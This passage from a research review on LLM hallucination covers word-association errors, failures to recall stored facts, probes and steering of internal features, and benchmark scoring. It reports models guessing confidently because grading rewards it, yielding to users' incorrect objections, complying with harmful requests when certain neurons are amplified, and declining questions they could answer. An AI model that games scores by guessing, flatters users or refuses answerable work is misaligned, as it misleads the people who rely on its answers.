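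The finding about size is less secure. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) had also reported more hallucination in larger models, after finetuning five models with between 410 million and 7 billion weights. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) suggests that larger models more readily extend a dominant pattern to cases it doesn't fit. But both sets of experiments compare models from different families, which differ in more than size. In the quiz questions that Kandpal and colleagues studied, larger models did better on rare facts. The two results are compatible if size helps a model store rare facts but also makes it favour the more common fact when two compete. Nobody has shown that hallucination of this kind keeps increasing with size up to the scale of current chatbots.

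For large models, Yuji Zhang and colleagues offer only a few examples. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly gave a 0% chance that a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box would be alive when someone opened it. When they described the box at greater length, its answer was 50%, which is correct for the well-known version of the puzzle with a live cat. DeepSeek-V3 listed Kaplan as an author of a paper on scaling laws that he didn't write, apparently because he wrote a more famous one. These examples fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it because a few fitting examples are easy to find.

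Their method for reducing the errors provides better evidence that the rarer information was available. It compares the model's predictions for the full prompt with those for a prompt that has the neglected word masked, and favours answers that the word makes more likely. Suppose the model gives Kim Jong Un a probability of 0.5 and a real singer 0.1 when the prompt includes "singer", but 0.6 and 0.01 when that word is masked. The word makes the real singer 10 times as likely and Kim Jong Un slightly less likely, so the method chooses the singer. In one test, models had to end a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar word, as in "Action speaks louder than thoughts". The method raised the score of Llama-2-7b-chat from 28.8% to 41.9% without further training. The instruction had therefore affected the model's probabilities, but not enough to outweigh the familiar ending.

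### Einstein or Witten

Researchers can't control how often words appear in a commercial chatbot's training data, but they can choose the questions they ask it. Hu and colleagues wrote a test called TrapQA, which combines everyday questions, including the one about the car wash, with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Most of the description fits both men, and only the last detail rules out Einstein.

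In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did. If a model answers both of these probes correctly and still chooses Einstein, it seems to have had the facts and failed to use them. The models had no web access:

| Model | Errors with little or no reasoning | Errors with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.50% | 3.15% |
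| GPT-5.2 | 11.76% | 10.26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.90% | 6.22% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.23% | 10.56% |

Gemini helped to write the questions, so its lead may not mean much. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, there were no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.38%. Evidently, these models can easily compare two profiles but have difficulty retrieving the decisive fact when they need it.

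The probes measure how much of this difficulty comes from missing knowledge. With little reasoning, Claude answered both probes correctly for 76% of the questions, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. Across the eight settings, between 36% and 80% of the errors occurred on questions where the model had answered both probes correctly, and at most 5.5% where it had answered both incorrectly.

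Some correct answers to the probes will have been lucky guesses, because the probes are yes-or-no questions. Of the 699 errors Claude made with little reasoning, 424 came from cases where it answered both probes correctly and 266 from cases where it answered only one correctly. If Claude had learned one fact and guessed the other wrongly in each of the 266 cases, about as many similar guesses would have been right, and those cases would be among the 424. That would still leave about 158 errors, or 23% of the total, in which Claude had learned both facts but chose the wrong person. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but models released as recently as early 2026 fail to use facts they have learned often enough to matter.

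It is harder to say whether word association causes these failures. The wrong scientist was the more famous of the two in 61% of the questions, yet models made fewer errors on those questions in all eight settings. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning erred 8.2% of the time when the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5% of the time otherwise. Perhaps models have learned more about famous people and can rule them out more easily. Hu and colleagues conclude that models are misled by a scientist's association with a particular prize, post or university, rather than by fame in general. That would be consistent with the results, but they did not measure how often scientists' names appear with these prizes, posts or universities in a corpus.

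They also present a theorem that the model's preference for the wrong answer is at least about as strong as that answer's advantage in the training data. The theorem assumes that once the prompt has named the two candidates, nothing else in it changes the balance between them. Suppose the corpus favours Einstein over Witten by nine to one. The remark about the Nobel Prize should make Einstein very unlikely, but under this assumption the odds stay at nine to one and the model still prefers Einstein. The theorem's assumption therefore already contains most of its conclusion. In practice the models answered most of the questions correctly, so the decisive detail usually did affect their answers.

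In a weaker version of the claim, the prompt can multiply or divide each candidate's weight by up to a factor of B. The wrong answer is then certain to win only if its advantage in the corpus is greater than B². If B is 10, the advantage has to exceed 100 to 1. This version is more reasonable, but without measurements of B or the frequencies, it doesn't predict which questions a model will get wrong.

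### When the question contains the answer

Each of the 500 everyday questions includes the decisive fact in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall it, as it does for the scientist questions. In one everyday question, someone has to report a toll error to payroll, which scans receipts, and to the toll agency, which gives refunds only for original receipts. Asked what to submit to payroll, a model chose the original, although payroll could use a copy, leaving the original for the agency. On 211 of the 500 questions, at least one of the four models failed.

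The questions require only common sense, so missing facts about the world can't explain these errors. The cause could be a strong association, here between refunds and original receipts, or careless reading of a slightly contrived situation. Separating the two would require similar questions without a tempting option, and the researchers report none. The results show that models sometimes neglect information in a question, but not how often an association is the cause.

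McKenna and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of neglect in inference tasks, where a model has to judge whether one statement implies another. For example, "Ottawa has a cold winter" does not imply "Ottawa is the capital of Canada", though both are true. The right answer depends only on the two statements, so the task separates reasoning about a statement from remembering it. According to Hu and colleagues, the study found that models may rely on whether the second statement appears in their training data instead of on the first statement. It also found a bias linked to relative frequency. The study used models from 2023, and the everyday questions are the closest thing here to a repeat of that test on newer ones. Results on those questions suggest that the problem has shrunk in the best models but has not gone away.

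Sun and colleagues change the question in the opposite way, keeping the misleading trigger words, which need not be next to each other in the prompt, and replacing the rest. This isolates the words that are enough to make the model repeat a falsehood. Theirs is also the only one of these tests on questions that looks for the association in the model's own training documents. So far, no experiment has combined such a search with models as new as those tested in TrapQA.

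### Missing facts and facts out of reach

Some errors that look like ignorance may be failures to recall facts the model has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. One fact was that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to the answer and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. To show that it knew the fact, the model had to pass a harder test without the article. It had to answer each of four questions correctly more than half the time. Two asked for the club in different words, and two asked for the band in different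 words.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but, without reasoning, could not recall 25–33% of them. The share of facts stored was only a few percentage points lower for rare facts than for popular ones, but the share recalled was often more than 25 points lower. Calderon and colleagues therefore argue that errors on rare facts, which Kandpal and colleagues had taken as a sign that models struggle to learn them, are now mostly failures of recall.

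The definitions exaggerate the difference between storing a fact and knowing it, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had an 80% chance of passing each of the two and a 93% chance of passing each of the four, and the tests were independent, it would appear to have stored 96% of the facts and to know only 75%. The tests are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but it also inflates the gap between popular and rare facts. Stronger evidence, which avoids this problem, is that models were worse at producing the answer when a question reversed the order of the article, but no worse at picking it from a list. They must have had some record of these facts that they couldn't reach from the question alone.

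Models are also more likely to have stored facts from Wikipedia than from most other sources, because developers probably train on it and its facts tend to appear elsewhere too. A model that has stored 98% of these facts may have stored far fewer birthdays from obituaries or titles of dissertations. The singleton experiments are still the better guide for such facts.

Reasoning before answering let models recall 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. It also greatly reduced the errors of Claude and DeepSeek on the scientist questions, though it helped GPT-5.2 little and Gemini not at all. The older experiments on finetuning and overshadowing mostly measured answers that models gave without reasoning first. The mechanisms studied in those experiments may well operate in current models, but the reported error rates are probably higher than those of a model that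 reasons first.

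## Evidence from inside the network

Researchers who see only a model's answers have to infer whether it lacked a fact or failed to use it. Those with access to the model's weights can also examine the calculations that lead to an answer. Some have looked for internal signs that a name is unfamiliar to the model, and others for signs that an answer is false.

### Reading activations and changing them

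As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, and each produces 2,048 activations per token.

A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. To build one for hallucination, researchers label many answers as right or wrong and look for the weighted sum of activations that best separates the two groups. They usually report the probe's AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

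A high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information, or even that the probe has detected more than the wording of the question. If most of the hard questions mention the year 2025, a probe can do well by detecting the year. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, therefore compared probes with classifiers that saw only the question. The probe was at most about 3 percentage points better at predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly. It was 7.4 points better at predicting whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer, and 16.3 points better at the same prediction for Gemma 2 2B.

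Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to break the activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

Researchers test for a causal effect by raising or lowering the activity of a feature or a group of neurons while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. These tests need a comparison with random features or neurons, because any large enough disturbance can alter an answer.

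### Michael Batkin, Michael Jordan and Andrej Karpathy

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. When they gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the chat format, it continued with "pickleball", as a base model would. When they asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

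In the chat, features related to sport made the model more likely to name a sport. A group of features that Lindsey and colleagues label "can't answer" had a stronger effect, making the model more likely to apologize. Features that are active in all kinds of chats activate this group, so declining appears to be the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group more strongly.

The model answered "Basketball" when asked the same question about Michael Jordan. Features specific to Jordan activated more general features for known people and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers activated these general features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes responded with words like "Hypothetical"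 or "Underspecified".

The same mechanism could explain some hallucinations that occur without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Several of the known-answer and known-person features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by him too. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name but lacked the answer. Alternatively, it may have stored the title of one of his papers and failed to recall it, as GPT-5 did with many facts in the tests by Calderon and colleagues.

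For an error like this to occur, the model must fail to decline and then pick a false answer. Word association may well affect which answer it picks, since Karpathy and the famous paper probably appear together in many documents about deep learning, though the researchers didn't count them. But that association doesn't explain why the model declined to answer for Batson.

This account is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the other interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The features also belong to a simplified copy of the network. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the successful cases. Their hallucination examples cover a handful of questions to one model, and they give no figures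 for how often each intervention worked.

### Familiar names in smaller models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in smaller models and measured their effect on more questions. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, including "Michael Joordan" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

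They then put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost all of them. Removing that feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals, and strengthening the known-name feature reduced them slightly. The interventions were strong, about twice the size of the existing activations, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

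The features came from the base model, before any training in how to decline, so post-training seems to have used an existing signal. This signal also affects recall. Some attention components carry facts from the position of the name to the end of the question, and they attend less to unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names.

A model can have a familiarity signal and still hardly ever decline to answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion weights on famous, obscure and invented names. Probes separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99. But in 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of whom were obscure or invented, the models declined twice and hedged once. So not all language models decline by default, and whether they do probably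 depends on post-training.

Familiarity is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right. The smallest model separated the famous athletes from the invented ones almost perfectly. Under strict grading, however, it gave consistently correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, while the largest model did so for 19. Under more lenient grading, the figures were 6 and 33. Small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

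Some refusals have little to do with familiar names. Qwen3-1.7B declined to answer 147 of Kazei's 784 questions. All 147 were about events after its training data ended, and nearly every question about such events included a year. The model declined none of the questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got two-thirds of them wrong.

Kazei also found that steering can change the start of an answer more than the rest. Pushing Qwen's activations towards refusal made it begin with a typical refusal phrase every time, but only about a third of the answers actually declined. Making the model start with that phrase, without changing its activations, led it to decline equally often. Pushing the activations away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers and left the correct answers intact. This suggests that the intervention affected whether the model tried to answer, not which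 facts it could recall.

### A few neurons among millions

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched six open models with 4 to 70 billion weights for neurons that predict hallucination. They asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote its answer, and trained a classifier that ignores most neurons. The neurons it used as signs of hallucination, which they call H-Neurons, made up at most 0.035% of the total.

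Using only these neurons, the classifier correctly sorted 70% to 84% of answers to trivia questions, compared with 56% to 68% using the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On questions about invented things, such as a nonexistent medicine, its accuracy was 72% to 97% for five of the models, but 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing.

Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying their activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading text, give in to a user's incorrect objections and comply with harmful requests. For each increase of 1 in the factor, the rates of these behaviors rose by an average of about 3.0 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent a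 general tendency to comply, which would include answering when a model should abstain. This interpretation is plausible, but two of the four tests concern flattery and safety, and none measures how often a model invents facts when asked an ordinary question.

The classifiers also worked on the corresponding base models, so the signal probably dates from pretraining. Gao and colleagues attribute it to next-token prediction, but their experiment can't show this, because pretraining also determines which facts a model has learned.

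Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Detection worked again, but the causal effect was small. Switching off nine H-Neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, but switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so the choice of neurons accounted for only about one point. In the medical model, accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

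Removing a supposed cause of hallucination unexpectedly lowered accuracy. This may be because the models refused to answer more often, since the researchers graded refusals as wrong.

The selection of neurons was also partly arbitrary. Of the 22 neurons that the classifiers picked for Gemma, 19 were closely correlated in activity with neurons that were not picked, and no neuron was picked for all three sets of questions. The evidence is more consistent with a signal spread over many neurons, with any one analysis finding a few of them, than with a small group of neurons responsible for hallucination.

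### Do truth probes carry over?

Other probes test whether a statement is true, rather than whether the name in a question is familiar. According to *Detection Without Correction* (2026), Azaria and Mitchell showed that probes could separate true statements from false ones better than the model's output probabilities could. But probes trained on one dataset often did badly on others, which suggested that they had picked up peculiarities of the data. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that probes trained on many datasets generalised to new ones. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, based on the finding that probes for different tasks had little in common.

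Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction (such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical judgements. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but scored only about 0.55 at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on each, so a general signal exists, but training on a single dataset can miss it.

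The model may not use this general signal. Pushing the activations along it made answers slightly worse, while pushing them along signals specific to one kind of truth increased the model's confidence in correct answers.

Results can also depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple affirmative statements classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. However, it misclassified nearly all the negated versions up to layer 10, and it handled both kinds only in the middle layers.

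Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that represent uncertainty rather than truth. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, they found a feature whose activity just before an answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature was also active on passages about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. This is some of the best evidence that a model can represent not knowing something, rather than just a name being rare, though with an AUROC of 0.73 the feature misses many errors.

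Probes can also detect fabrications while a model is writing. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained them to flag invented names, dates and references in long answers (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, 2025). Claude 4 Sonnet supplied the labels using web search, and agreed with a human annotator on 84% of 50 items. For Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method based on sampled answers. Probes trained on long answers worked well on short ones, but not the other way round. They also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems.

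These probes also worked on text written by other models. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), probes on the activations of a second model, which only read the text, detected claims that a supplied document didn't support with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89. A probe on a second model can't detect the first model's uncertainty directly, so it must pick up something in the text, such as a detail that is implausible or doesn't match the document. A probe's success at detecting hallucinations therefore doesn't prove that the model that wrote them had any internal sign of its own ignorance.

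*Detection Without Correction* found that activations were useful for detecting hallucinations, but that trying to correct them by steering had no effect.

### When a false answer looks like a recalled fact

Word counts could still play a large role in a model that has familiarity features, because the model could learn which names are familiar from how often they appear. Frequency also seems to shape how models represent facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that OLMo models and GPT-J were much more likely to form a simple internal representation of a relation, such as the one between countries and their capitals, if the paired names often appeared together in the training data.

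A program that picks the word most often seen with "Canada" always gives an answer. If a model is more likely to decline when a name is unfamiliar, it is doing more than ranking possible answers by how often they appear with the name. This safeguard may still fail when a familiar name is strongly associated with a false answer.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this by having Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. In their example, a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together.

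By this measure, 16% of Llama's wrong answers and 14% of Mistral's were associated hallucinations. Associated hallucinations were more common for popular subjects. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 1% of Llama's answers were associated hallucinations and 94% were other hallucinations. For the subjects with the most page views, the figures were 14% and 34%.

Associated hallucinations were much harder to tell from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

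| Signal | Associated hallucinations | Other hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token before the answer | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views alone detected the other hallucinations nearly as well as the probes did. Much of what the probes pick up may therefore be how well known the subject is.

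Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to decline questions. After training on 1,000 of the other hallucinations, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on 1,000 associated hallucinations, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

These results fit co-occurrence bias, but the researchers did not count any names in a corpus. A prediction can also depend on a name because of its form, for instance if a model guesses a birthplace from a surname. The shares of 14% and 16% also depend on the threshold. The threshold is an average, so some correct answers must fall below it, and a lower one would classify more errors as associated. The associated errors were chosen because they resemble correct answers in one respect, so it is less surprising that they resemble them in others.

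In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) controlled the associations in the training data. They invented 20,000 people with six details each, such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small models on some of them. A person's surname determined a detail with a set probability, and otherwise the detail was random. As this probability rose, probes and other detectors became much worse at identifying hallucinations. Training the models to decline questions about unfamiliar people also became less effective, and models with a billion weights did no better than smaller ones. If surnames determine birth cities 90% of the time, a guess based on the surname is usually right, so a model's high confidence is mostly justified and gives little warning when the guess is wrong.

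They found a similar pattern in two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on short factual questions. To measure association, they divided the number of Wikipedia articles mentioning both the subject and the model's answer by the number mentioning either. If 30 articles mention the subject, 40 mention the answer and 20 mention both, then 50 mention at least one, and the overlap is 20/50, or 0.4. Detection got steadily worse as overlap increased, and in the group with the highest overlap most detectors barely beat chance. Ni and colleagues found that high overlap is a sign of correct answers, so it isn't necessarily misleading. But true and false answers in that group are both closely tied to the subject, so detectors have less information to tell them apart.

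Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 through an online service, so they could not read the models' activations. They could measure only the models' stated confidence and the consistency of their answers, both of which rose with overlap. It is unknown whether probes would fail on these models in the same way.

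## Tests with short factual questions

Probes and steering require access to a model's weights, which companies rarely give to outsiders. A simpler method that works on any model is to ask it questions with known answers and count the errors. Most of these tests use questions with one short answer, because long answers are much harder to grade. The results depend on which questions the researchers choose and how they score "I don't know".

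### How the tests work

The best-known test of this kind is OpenAI's SimpleQA, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). It has 4,326 questions written by people, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time. The question writers also checked answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong. A second person then answered it independently, and it stayed in the test only if the two people agreed.

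A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and advice to look it up online counts as not attempted. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may also have scored is incorrect, even if it expresses uncertainty. OpenAI also has a test called PersonQA, with questions about publicly available facts about people.

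Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) report in *SimpleQA Verified* that SimpleQA is repetitive, with 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the test to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and dropping some questions with doubtful answers, and they corrected others. They also dropped about 800 because the websites that supported the answers restrict how AI companies use their pages.

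HalluLens, Bang and colleagues' benchmark, includes two tests with opposite ideal results. PreciseWikiQA uses questions that a language model writes from Wikipedia pages. Most models have presumably trained on Wikipedia, so an ideal model would answer every question. The questions in NonExistentRefusal are about things that don't exist, so an ideal model would decline them all. Agnimo and colleagues point out that this test measures failure to abstain and doesn't directly identify fabricated statements. A model that always declined would get a perfect score on NonExistentRefusal and fail PreciseWikiQA completely.

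The invented names also limit what word association can explain. If a model describes something that doesn't exist, its answer can't come from words that often appeared with the full name, although parts of the name may have their own associations.

The test with the most up-to-date public results is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used an AI agent to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and to filter out questions that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. In the prompt, they tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A fourth grade, "partially correct", is for answers that are accurate but not precise enough. For example, if the heating value of a kind of coke is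 24.8 and the question requires one decimal place, "25" is partially correct.

### One set of answers, five scores

Suppose three models take a 100-question test. Model A gets 50 right, gets 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Model B gets 55 right, gets 45 wrong, and never abstains. Model C gets 90 right, gets 8 wrong, and abstains on 2.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
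| Accuracy (right out of all) | 50% | 55% | 90% | C, B, A |
| Wrong out of all | 10% | 45% | 8% | C, A, B |
| Wrong out of attempted | 10/60 = 17% | 45/100 = 45% | 8/98 = 8% | C, A, B |
| Wrong out of not right | 10/50 = 20% | 45/45 = 100% | 8/10 = 80% | A, C, B |
| Right minus wrong | 40 | 10 | 82 | C, A, B |

Any of the three middle rows could be reported as the hallucination rate. For SimpleQA, OpenAI uses wrong answers as a share of all questions, while Artificial Analysis uses wrong answers as a share of the questions not answered correctly. By Artificial Analysis's definition, C has a hallucination rate of 80%, although it answers only 8% of all questions wrong.

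The wrong-out-of-not-right rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer rather than declining when it doesn't have the right one. This is useful, but the rate can get worse when a model improves. If C learned the answers to the two questions it now declines, it would have 92 right and 8 wrong, and its hallucination rate would rise from 80% to 100%. The other two rates can be low because a model rarely answers. A model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 99 has a rate of 0% on both.

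SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right. It equals twice the number of right answers divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number of attempts. Model A scores 100/160, or 62.5%. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, if the answer is right, 2 to the numerator, so a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For model A, that is any chance above 31%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing, and credit Adam Kalai with pointing this out.

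### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The theorem of Kalai and colleagues about rare facts covers only base models. Post-training is supposed to remove hallucinations, but in the second half of their 2025 paper, they argue that hallucinations survive it because developers optimize models for tests that reward guessing.

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero, an answer with probability q of being right earns q points on average. Even a birthday picked at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so abstaining never scores better on average. Model B could be model A with guessing switched on. If A guessed on the 40 questions it declines and got 5 right, its results would match B's exactly. Its accuracy would rise by 5 points, and its number of false answers would more than quadruple.

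Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way, giving no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates responses to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Judging by its grading instructions, an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair response containing hallucinations.

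In their announcement of the paper, Kalai and colleagues give a real example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the report released with the model in 2025. On SimpleQA, the older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers. It attempted 51 percentage points more of the questions but got only 2 points more right. This suggests that few of the extra guesses were right, though the comparison is rough because the models are different.

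This argument concerns whether a model answers, not which false answer it gives, so it doesn't compete with the word-association explanation.

### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should deduct points for wrong answers and state in the prompt how confident the model should be before it answers. The size of the deduction follows from the stated confidence t. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer lose x points. An answer with probability q of being right then earns, on average,

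q − (1 − q) × x

For the model to gain by answering exactly when q is greater than t, this has to be zero at q = t. That gives

x = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The first version of the paper mistakenly prints 2 points for 75%. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds.

With a penalty of 3, model A would score 50 − 30 = 20, B would score 55 − 135 = −80, and C would score 90 − 24 = 66. With a penalty of 9, only C would score above zero, with 18. These scores assume that the models' answers stay the same, but a model told the penalty should change which questions it answers.

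Several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalised wrong answers, and Wei and colleagues suggested doing so for SimpleQA in 2024. Kalai and colleagues also want the instructions to state the confidence target, because otherwise no single level of caution is best. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure will score lower than it could on a test with a penalty of 1, where it should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If each question states its target, one policy is best for all of them, and researchers can check whether a model follows it by comparing its accuracy and error rates at different targets. Kalai and colleagues also want penalties in the main benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, since a few specialised hallucination tests would have little influence while hundreds of others reward guessing.

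### Objections

Kalai and colleagues present no experiment in which a change in grading changes how much a model hallucinates, and this is the biggest gap in their argument. They prove that guessing raises scores, which is not in doubt. But they only infer that developers shape models to raise these scores, and their own announcement says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The inference is plausible, because developers advertise benchmark results and use them partly to choose between models. However, OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini, which was much more cautious than its predecessor, even though it was slightly less accurate, so developers can evidently reduce guessing without waiting for the benchmarks to change.

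A stated target also helps only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. When Wei and colleagues asked models from 2024 for their confidence as a percentage, all the models overstated it. If a model is right only half the time when it reports 80% confidence, then with a target of 75% it would answer those questions and lose an average of one point on each. Asking the same question repeatedly may still show how likely the model is to be right. Wei and colleagues also asked each question 100 times, and for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the frequency of the most common answer was roughly equal to the chance that the answer was correct.

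Models might also learn to follow a confidence target when the prompt includes one but keep guessing when it doesn't. Few users write "answer only if you are 75% sure" before a question, so better scores on tests that state a target might not carry over to ordinary use.

The right size for the penalty is also unclear. A software patch that fails its tests does less harm than a wrong drug dose, and a programmer may prefer a doubtful patch to none. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the harm an error would do, which is impractical to estimate, so they settle for a somewhat arbitrary target as long as the test states it. They also concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, because errors differ in seriousness and there are many ways to express doubt. Under SimpleQA's rules, for example, the hedged answer about van Dijk gets the same grade as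 a confident falsehood.

### Who has adopted such scoring

The main score on Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions. Each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, so it is worth answering at any confidence above 50%. As Jackson and colleagues describe them, the instructions call for confidence but don't specify how much. This scoring also favors declining to answer. When the test came out, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36.

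The company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, combines nine tests. According to Artificial Analysis, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. With these weights, answering a question raises model A's expected score only if the answer has more than about a 56% chance of being right, so the index discourages wild guesses. But the index has the same flaw as the hallucination rate. If model C learned its last two answers, it would gain 0.2 points for accuracy but lose 1 point for its higher hallucination rate, so its index would fall.

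The other eight tests in the index include a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, which still grades answers as right or wrong. Artificial Analysis also uses the exam's multiple-choice questions in a separate index for models that make decisions, where models can decline to answer. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but it is not part of the main ranking.

### Scores in late 2026

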